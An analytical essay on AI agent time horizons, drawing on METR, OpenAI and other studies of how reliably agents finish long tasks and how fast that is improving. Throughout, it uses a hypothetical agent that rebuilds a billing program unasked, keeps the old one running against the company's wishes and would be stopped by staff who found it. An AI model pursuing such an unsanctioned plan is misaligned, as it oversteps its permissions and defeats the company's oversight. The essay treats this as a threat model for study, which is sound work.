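Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that the first step works better than he had believed, and he now expects full automation of AI research sooner. He changed his mind much less about the second step. A doubling in speed without obvious shortages counts against the view that a lack of computing power would stop the loop early, but a shortage could still come later, when many more AI researchers are competing for the same machines. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for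 the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion.

### What could slow the trend?

The most obvious limit is cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, it would have cost at least $23,000 a day. A 62% rise every month would multiply the median cost by more than 300 in a year, so growth at that rate can't last long. If longer horizons depend on rapidly growing budgets, horizons will grow more slowly once budget growth slows.

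The evidence on how much spending matters is mixed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with METR's view that computing power was not the cause, though inputs also include staff and data. But the price of achieving the same result has fallen quickly. According to Malo and colleagues, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of tasks on Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. Most companies may therefore be able to afford week-long tasks within a few months of the first expensive success.

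Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, may also have given a temporary boost. A developer that uses 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise its total computation by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the total, another tenfold increase would make the total more than five times as large. Later gains will therefore require far more additional computation than the early ones did, unless developers find more efficient methods.

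Long tasks also make this kind of training harder. An agent that works five times as fast as a person needs 12 minutes for a one-hour task and 33 hours for a 167-hour one. If training scores only the final result, the developer gets one score from the long task in the time it could have gotten 167 from one-hour tasks. The developer could also score the steps along the way, but somebody would have to know which steps lead to success.

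The developer also needs enough long tasks to train on, with results that a computer can judge. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Month-long projects often have both problems. A model might instead learn skills on shorter tasks and apply them to longer ones, as optimists about the trend have to expect.

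None of these limits has yet clearly slowed the growth in measured horizons. They cast more doubt on the dates for month-long tasks at 80% than on those for week-long tasks at 50%, because the later dates require the same growth rate to continue for much longer.

### How earlier extrapolations fared

METR's original trend turned out to be too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At seven months per doubling, the best models would have reached about 6 hours by September 2026 and 40 hours only in March 2028. If the reports about Astra are right, they reached 40 hours about 18 months earlier. A four-month doubling time would have predicted about 23 hours for September 2026, which is closer.

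Forecasters who allowed for faster growth could still be too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, her median estimate, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In her later post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent growth might have been faster. Within about a month of her forecast, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Astra's reported horizon of a work week would be at or above the top of her range, with months of the year still to go.

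Predictions of much faster growth have also failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

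The next year he erred in the other direction. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.) METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that range.

AI 2027 used a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. A commenter under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read its prediction for the end of 2025 as an 80% horizon of four hours. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter thought this was strong evidence against the curve. He doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's figure, and no model with a published horizon did. But Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in April 2026, more than seven times GPT-5's figure. The comparison is rough because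 METR changed its task suite between the two measurements.

The prediction for 2025 therefore missed by only a few months, but the same curve climbed much more steeply afterwards. Naam says that by November 2026 the curve had agents completing tasks that take people months. The best reported horizon is about a week, even at a 50% success rate. Lifland nevertheless puts AI's acceleration of research at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because task length and research speedup are different measures.

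This record covers less than two years and only a handful of forecasts. It gives no reason to expect forecasts to be consistently too early or too late, but it suggests that anyone using the table should allow for a year or more of error either way, even for targets only a few doublings away.

### Does the trend need an even scale?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to charts of AI progress. He writes that judging whether AI is accelerating requires an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, because a rise of one degree is always the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that nobody has such a scale for AI capability.

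He compares the problem to a mathematics test. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, since the next ten points may require a small improvement or an enormous one.

Measuring time horizons in hours doesn't establish how much capability has grown. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is a little more than one doubling among many. Lewis sees no way to establish which scale is right. He thinks the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of Epoch's index show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

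Epoch's index has points of equal size only because it assumes that an S-shaped curve with the same basic shape relates scores to capability on every benchmark. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Benchmark developers also choose tasks that can separate the models of their day, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. For this reason, Lewis thinks the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both task horizons and Epoch's index, could come from a measurement flaw they share. The two charts should not count as independent confirmations.

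The objection weakens METR's estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast more than it weakens the dates in the table. That estimate compares points gained per year before and after October 2025, which works only if all points are equal in size. If points at the upper end of Anthropic's index have become easier to gain, the company could appear to accelerate while improving at a constant rate. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

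Predicting when agents will reach a 40-hour horizon requires much less. Whether an agent completes half of a given set of 40-hour tasks doesn't depend on how the chart's axis is drawn. Relabelling the axis in index points would change the shape of the line but not the day a model crosses the 40-hour mark. The company with the old billing program only needs to know whether an agent can rebuild it, not how much more capable the agent has become.

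The forecast still assumes that horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. The evidence for this is that they have done so across many earlier doublings, and plotting them on a logarithmic axis adds no further support. The record is weakest for week-long and month-long tasks, because METR has few human timings above eight hours. Four people attempting a single 167-hour task would need 668 hours of paid work, and METR would need many such tasks to measure a month-long horizon directly.

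## How reliable must an agent be to finish a long plan?

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours fails at half of the 40-hour tasks it tries. A company that needed its billing program rebuilt by the end of the month would want much better odds. How soon agents could become that reliable depends on how the risk of failure builds up over a long task.

### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same small risk of making an unrecoverable error in each hour that a task would take a human. This risk is the hazard rate, λ.

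Divide a task of T hours into n equal slices, so that the risk in each slice is λT/n. The agent has to get through every slice, so its chance of success is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get thinner. At the 50% horizon, h, this chance is one half, so λ must equal ln 2 ÷ h. Substituting this into the formula gives:

success = 2^(−T/h)

The 50% horizon therefore works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Every additional h hours halves the chance of success, so doubling a task's length squares that chance. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

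The table applies the formula to a 40-hour plan. For comparison, the last column uses the logistic curve through Claude Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, assuming the curve's slope stays the same as models improve.

| 50% horizon | Success on a 40-hour plan, constant hazard | Success on a 40-hour plan, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 18% | 32% |
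| 32 hours | 42% | 45% |
| 64 hours | 65% | 60% |
| 128 hours | 81% | 73% |

An agent with a 128-hour horizon, more than three work weeks, would still fail at one in five 40-hour plans under constant hazard and at more than one in four on the logistic curve. Under constant hazard, an agent with a 16-hour horizon makes a fatal error about once every 23 hours of human time. To complete 95% of 40-hour plans, it would have to cut that to about once every 780 hours.

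### How long the change would take

Suppose a plan is hopeless if it has a 5% chance of success and dependable if it has a 95% chance. Under constant hazard, a 40-hour plan goes from hopeless to dependable as the 50% horizon grows from 9.3 to 540 hours, or about 5.9 doublings. On the logistic curve, the horizon has to grow from 1.2 to about 1,300 hours, or about ten doublings.

| Doubling time | 5% to 95%, constant hazard | 5% to 95%, logistic curve |
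|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| 4 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 41 months | 70 months |

If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, 40-hour plans will become dependable in October 2027 under constant hazard, when the horizon reaches 540 hours, and in March 2028 on the logistic curve, when it reaches 1,300 hours. The models differ by only about five months on this date, but by about a year on when such plans stopped being hopeless. Under constant hazard, that was around the start of 2026, when the best horizon passed nine hours, and the logistic curve puts it earlier.

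### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The logistic curve is flatter at least partly because some tasks are much harder for agents than others of the same length. If an agent had a half-life of 64 hours on easy tasks and 4 hours on hard ones, and a test had equal numbers of each, the agent would complete 45% of the 16-hour tasks and 36% of the 32-hour tasks. An agent with a single half-life that completed 45% of the 16-hour tasks would complete only 20% of the 32-hour tasks.

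The agent's hazard is constant within every task. It fails at 94% of the hard 16-hour tasks, so almost all of its successes beyond that length are on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the combined results might therefore wrongly think that the agent becomes more reliable as a task goes on.

Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In February 2026 he nevertheless withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Hamilton (2026) had convinced him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to Ord's formula:

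success = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through its first few minutes rarely fail later. Better models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

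With k at 0.6, an agent's time horizon must double 9.8 times for its chance of finishing a 40-hour plan to rise from 5% to 95%, almost the same as on the logistic curve. The success rates for the four horizons in the first table would be 30%, 45%, 59% and 71%. The Weibull and logistic curves also fit METR's data about equally well.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November 2026 preprint, argues that neither curve can show how the hazard changes within a task. Zhao proves that if a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard could produce its whole logistic curve. Mythos Preview meets this condition, since its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is about 19% of its 50% horizon of 16 hours. Other mixtures could produce the same curve with hazards that fall within every task, or with hazards that rise within every task.

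Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a 20-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a 40-hour task, so the agent should succeed in both 20-hour runs about as often as it succeeds in one 40-hour run. If it succeeds in both more often than that, the first 20 hours of the 40-hour task must be safer than the next 20, so the hazard rises. This comparison assumes that a 20-hour task is like the first half of a 40-hour one.

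Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model, and for leading models the results mostly suggested a rising one. To rule out agreement caused by shared technical problems, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The result held for all five leading models on METR's original suite, and for three of the five with enough data on the newer suite. But when Zhao used only newer-suite tasks with human timings, the evidence for a rising hazard was no longer conclusive for any of the ten leading models.

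Another analysis of the same data supports the same conclusion. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring an agent to succeed in four out of four attempts shortens its 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, compared with the factor of four expected under constant hazard.

Longer tasks may simply contain harder problems, so that a 40-hour task is more than twice as difficult as a 20-hour one. These results therefore don't prove that agents get worse or accumulate errors as they work. Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data cannot confirm. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and programming for the preprint, and Zhao checked the results.

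The repeated runs suggest that the success rate on one particular plan would rise faster than the logistic curve implies. Zhao's median estimate of k for leading models on the newer suite is about 1.9. If better models have the same k and stretch the timescale of every task by the same factor, the success rate on any single task would rise from 5% to 95% in about three doublings, or 11 to 12 months at recent rates. The average over all 40-hour tasks would take longer to rise that much because agents would become dependable on easy tasks first and on hard ones much later. The company might therefore see agents go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at rebuilding its billing program within a year, but it would not know in advance when that improvement would start.

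### Do errors cause more errors?

A direct test of how risk develops requires the same job at different lengths. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a job that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

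All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on, so the hazard rose.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models remained almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Making models larger did not solve this problem, although it reduced the separate difficulty of working with long texts.

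Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did much better. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed steady even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in the conversation so far. Another possible reason they give is that the models work through each new turn without seeing their earlier reasoning.

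A second test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are from September 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since released stronger models. The newer repeated-run data, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, still do not rule out that hazards rise within more realistic tasks.

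The paper also shows why small improvements matter for long plans. If every step has the same chance of success p and any error makes the plan fail, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a plan of ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138, although the improvement would barely show on a short test.

### Retries and checkpoints

The hazard rate counts only errors the agent doesn't recover from. An agent that gets better at noticing and fixing its mistakes therefore has a lower hazard rate, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

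Checkpoints could greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing. If the 40-hour rebuilding is divided into ten four-hour parts, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard has an 84% chance of completing each part and an 18% chance of completing all ten in a row. If it noticed every failed part and could retry it once, with an independent 84% chance of success, its overall chance would rise to 77%. A second retry would raise it to 96%. But if it noticed only half of its failures and had one retry per part, its overall chance would be 38%.

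Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task mostly have the same result, so a retry helps less than it would if attempts were independent. On the logistic curve, a second independent attempt would raise the chance of completing a 40-hour task from 32% to 53%. With the level of agreement between runs that Zhao found to be typical of leading models, a second attempt would raise it to only about 38%.

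Sinha and colleagues found similar limits in their adding test. Taking the most common answer from several runs only slightly increased the length of task a model could complete. Asking non-reasoning models to check their own answers didn't fully prevent earlier errors from causing new ones. Removing earlier turns from the models' context helped, but an agent rebuilding a billing program can't discard its record of what it has already built.

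Agents also often fail to notice that anything is wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against their mistaken belief before they failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

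Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error was in a plan or policy that the agents would have carried out again. Wang and colleagues think independent reviewers who read the ignored evidence, or regular checks of the agents' beliefs against their surroundings, would catch more of these errors.

An AI model, Claude, annotated the study's runs, most of which were far shorter than a week of human work. Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs, so their results don't show how often agents recover. This selection largely explains why they found no response that removed the error that led to failure, because a run in which an agent had fixed its only serious error would probably have succeeded and been left out.

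Some errors also affect things outside the agent's own files. In one published run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

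Retries can make such damage worse. An agent that returns to a checkpoint may repeat a payment it has already made, and ordinary protections against duplicates may not work because the model words its request differently the second time. In the billing example, the agent could easily restore an earlier version of the code, but it could not take back invoices it had already sent.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

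In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the excitement over METR's estimate for Mythos Preview. He called a 50% success rate a low bar and argued that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which METR's chart does not address because it uses that rate. He also pointed out that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

METR agrees with much of this, warning in its note on the limits of time horizons that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some tasks need success rates above 98% before automation is worthwhile, especially if errors are damaging and hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the remaining human work, because an agent that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

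A success rate of 50% is more useful when the work is easy to check. The company could test a rebuilt billing program by running last year's invoices through both versions and discarding the new one if the totals differed. It would still have to pay for failed attempts, but customers would never see them.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown almost equally fast, so requiring a higher success rate does not appear to change the rate of progress. Ord points out that a constant hazard rate would explain this, because halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate. Marcus's objection is therefore a reason to expect dependable agents later, but not to expect slower growth.

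How far the date moves is much less clear. Under constant hazard, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. But Ord later found that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length the logistic curve gives. The two curves fit the existing data about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the fastest recent rate. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

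Even the 80% horizon is disputed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and concluded that METR's figures were about ten times too high. He estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at less than a minute, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its curve already includes much of this variation, because METR fits the curve to all tasks at each length. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had done a similar analysis and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If Moss is right and recent rates continue, agents will reach a given 80% horizon 12 to 13 months later than METR's figures imply.

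METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be broken, because even a perfect agent would score only 98% on a benchmark with 2% broken tasks. Marcus is right that a model that solves most of METR's tasks half the time still has room to improve at higher success rates, but the current suite is too small to measure progress near 99%.

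People don't meet such a standard on these tasks either. In METR's original data, the people it hired succeeded at only about half of the tasks that took around 90 minutes, though METR thinks they often failed for irrelevant reasons. A fairer test of reliability would compare agents with professionals who know the job and have colleagues to check their work.

The objection matters less for a plan that nobody assigned. A company wouldn't schedule a rebuild with an 18% chance of success, but it would have good reason to worry if an agent had an 18% chance of keeping the old billing program running against the company's wishes. Whether an agent would attempt a plan with such odds is a separate question.

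## Do benchmark horizons carry over to long work in the real world?

The chances of finishing a 40-hour plan in the tables above come from METR's tasks and the curves fitted to the results. An agent might do much worse on a company's billing program, which nobody designed as a test. Even an agent that could do the work would need permission, time and money to finish it, and no benchmark shows whether it would get them.

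### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes all five in his critique. The table compares them with the unrequested rebuild of the billing program.

| Feature | METR's tasks | The unasked rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A computer scores every result | Old invoices can test the totals, but managers decide whether to keep the program |
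| Other agents | None | Employees work on the same code and may object |
| Resources | Few tasks require economy with a limited resource | Somebody pays for every hour of computing |
| Single mistakes | Very few tasks punish them | One wrong invoice can alert a customer |
| Surroundings | They rarely change unless the agent acts | Prices, tax rules and customers change during the work |

These differences matter less for the coding, which the agent can check against last year's invoices, than for persuading managers to keep the old program. The agent would have no automatic test of whether an argument was working, and one clumsy attempt might end the project.

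Kwa and colleagues also divided the differences into 16 "messiness factors" and gave a messiness score to every task that takes a person a minute or longer. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work.

That figure is hard to convert into a horizon. The messier tasks may also have been longer, in which case models would do worse on them even if messiness had no effect. The figure also describes models from early 2025 and before, when the best 50% horizons were under two hours. It is a reason to expect lower success on messy work, but it doesn't show how much lower for today's models.

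Witkin's second objection is that models may have memorised some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, and he thinks developers have almost certainly trained models on them. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven of those have public solutions, and another ten have public tasks but no public solutions. Memorisation would inflate the benchmark result without helping an agent work on one company's old billing program, which has no public solution. All 73 tasks that METR (2026) added in January also came from HCAST, so the newer suite may have the same weakness.

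He also suspects that METR's human times are too long, which would make every horizon too long. METR paid the people it timed $50–100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, but it also paid bonuses for success and for the fastest time. On a task that takes people four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn another $100 by taking an extra hour, but would lose $400 if somebody else then finished first. The payment scheme therefore encouraged both slow and fast work, so it doesn't show on its own that the times are too long.

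### Work that needs judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are nevertheless improving at this work. METR rates the evaluation designs produced by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while designs from models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff. Neither exercise gives a horizon in hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. An expert has to read every answer, whereas a computer can score thousands of coding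 tasks overnight.

Some OpenAI researchers report a similar weakness. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), they said that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must review closely before scaling it up. But one researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said that an idea began to work well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a change.

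One hard step of this kind is enough to make a long plan unlikely to succeed. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of rebuilding the billing program and, if it does, a 10% chance of persuading the managers to use it. Its chance of doing both is 5%, and becoming a perfect programmer would raise that only to 10%.

### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

Some evidence now comes from outside benchmarks. OpenAI has reported how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

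Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved code in the systems that run finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. Rebuilding a billing program looks more like the coding tasks with low success rates than like monitoring.

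In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam combines OpenAI's figures with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He concludes that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he predicts from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are much longer, at roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

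A factor of 33 is 5.0 doublings and a factor of 41 is 5.4. If horizons double every 3.6 to 4 months, performance on real research work would lag the benchmark-based estimates by 18 to 21 months. At seven months per doubling, the lag would be about three years.

Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upward before he made this comparison. Agents sometimes get ambiguous or impossible tasks, or their tools break, so some failures aren't evidence about their ability. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that solves 80% of the possible tasks will succeed at only 72% of all tasks. Its corrected 80% horizon is therefore the task length at which its recorded success rate is 72%. On a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, this correction would roughly double the 80% horizon.

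Naam says uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. If he had corrected too little and the true figure were 32 minutes, the benchmark-based estimate would still be more than 16 times too long. He describes the adjustment only for OpenAI, which may explain part of the difference between the two companies.

### Can the gap be a matter of measurement?

One reply is that METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI measures tasks by the speed of its own researchers, a two-hour task on METR's scale might count as only 12 minutes.

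If experts are ten times as fast, the upper end of the estimate, the gaps shrink from 33 and 41 to 3.3 and 4.1. These are 1.7 and 2.0 doublings, or six to eight months at recent rates. If experts are three times as fast, the remaining gaps are 11 and 14, or about three and a half doublings. Expert speed could therefore explain most of the difference, but not all of it.

The benchmark-based estimates could also be too high. Naam converts index scores into hours, which for the newest models means extrapolating beyond the horizons METR has measured well. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success was three to four hours, only 12 to 15 times as long as 16 minutes. But OpenAI's October models are probably stronger than that April model, so this comparison likely understates the gap.

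According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-coding tasks. With equal numbers of each, their overall success rate is 52%. If researchers come to trust the agents and make four-fifths of the tasks coding, the rate falls to 36%, although the agents have not changed. Researchers who learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly would raise the rate. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these effects was larger.

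Finally, benchmarks and workplaces may define success differently. An agent passes a METR task when its result satisfies the scorer, but a researcher may reject working code that colleagues can't maintain or that doesn't fit the rest of the system. Here the workplace figure is the better guide for a company that wants to delegate work. An agent that only wanted the old billing program to stay in service could ignore some of these demands, but it would still need code good enough for the company to keep.

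### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that real-world performance is falling further behind benchmark performance every month. Expert speed alone could not explain a widening gap, because if experts were always ten times as fast as METR's testers, the gap would be large but constant.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The table is based on a logistic curve through each month's two rates, with assumed task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

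| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The answer depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. At a 35% success rate, the horizon grew about as fast as METR's recent trend. At 50%, it grew somewhat more slowly, and the gap widened by a little less than one doubling a year. At 80%, it hardly changed.

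The last row is the least certain because it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

Impossible tasks could cause this pattern. If they made up a fifth of the tasks, the measured 80% horizon would stay very short however good the agents became, while the 50% horizon could keep growing. Agents that really were unreliable would produce much the same figures. OpenAI would have to publish why agents failed on short tasks to show which explanation is right.

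The 50% row gives later dates than METR's chart. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, the horizon must double 4.2 times to reach 40 hours. At 3.8 to 5.0 months per doubling, it would get there between February and July 2028, compared with September 2026 on the fastest benchmark trend. If OpenAI's hours measure an insider's time, though, the rebuilding might count as a ten-hour task, because the billing program's maintainer would need ten hours. Agents would then reach the required horizon between June and September 2027.

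Agents can already finish some tasks that would take a person days, even if they are still unreliable on tasks that take an afternoon. In September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October curve, extended well beyond the eight hours that the data cover, gives a 17% chance of success on 24-hour tasks and 13% on 40-hour ones.

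### How long do agents run in practice?

All these figures are about competence. Information on opportunity is harder to find, because companies more often publish how much they use agents than how long each agent works without interruption.

OpenAI counts usage in agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of continuous agent work. In October, its researchers ran 5.7 agent-workdays per person per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours of agent time a day, equivalent to almost two agents running nonstop for each researcher.

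The total could come from two runs of 23 hours or 276 runs of ten minutes, so it can't be used to work out how long a single run lasted. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time during periods of heavy use, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Much of the growth may therefore come from running more agents at once. Parallel agents can shorten a job that divides into independent parts, but they help much less when each fault can be found only after the previous one is fixed.

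More running time doesn't necessarily mean more finished work either. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown equally large gains in scientific output. Experiments per researcher did reach a record in August, but available computing power had also grown substantially.

People also intervene often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI between January and July needed at least one intervention. On an assigned task, an intervention usually helps the agent, for example by correcting a wrong assumption or supplying a missing password. But an employee who found an agent rebuilding the billing program unasked would probably stop it. Success rates that include human help are therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do with a goal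 of its own.

### What cuts a long plan short?

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, by Salesforce researchers (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026), describes the main limits on agents that work for days. It starts from four intervals: how much text fits into one model call, how long a computer process or session lasts, how long a person stays away, and how long the equipment works before something fails. A budget also caps the whole run. A task longer than any of these intervals needs some way to continue past it.

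When a scaffold summarises a long run to fit the model's context, the summary may leave out something important, such as the rule that one customer's invoices round down. Nijkamp and colleagues warn that summarising can silently erase facts and constraints. Their agent went through 47 context resets in ten days. If each reset had a 2% chance of losing something essential, an agent would get through all 47 without such a loss only 39% of the time. At 0.5% per reset, it would do so 79% of the time.

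The end of a session is a harder limit. If the company closes the agent's working environment after ten minutes, the agent loses its half-finished code along with its context, unless it has saved the code elsewhere.

Human check-ins can slow an agent because it may have to wait for permission or the person may cancel its work. With one visit a day, an eight-hour job could take most of a week if it raises five questions that each need a separate answer. An agent that needs no answers benefits from the long gaps between visits. At five times human speed, it can do 120 hours of human work between daily visits, three times what the rebuilding requires.

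Budgets limit a run just as time does. If the median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day paid for 5.7 agent-workdays, an hour of agent time cost roughly $50 and an eight-hour run about $420. A small company might notice an unexplained charge of that size, but at OpenAI it would be less than a fifth of what the median researcher spends in a day.

A larger budget doesn't always let an agent complete a longer plan. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tested the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

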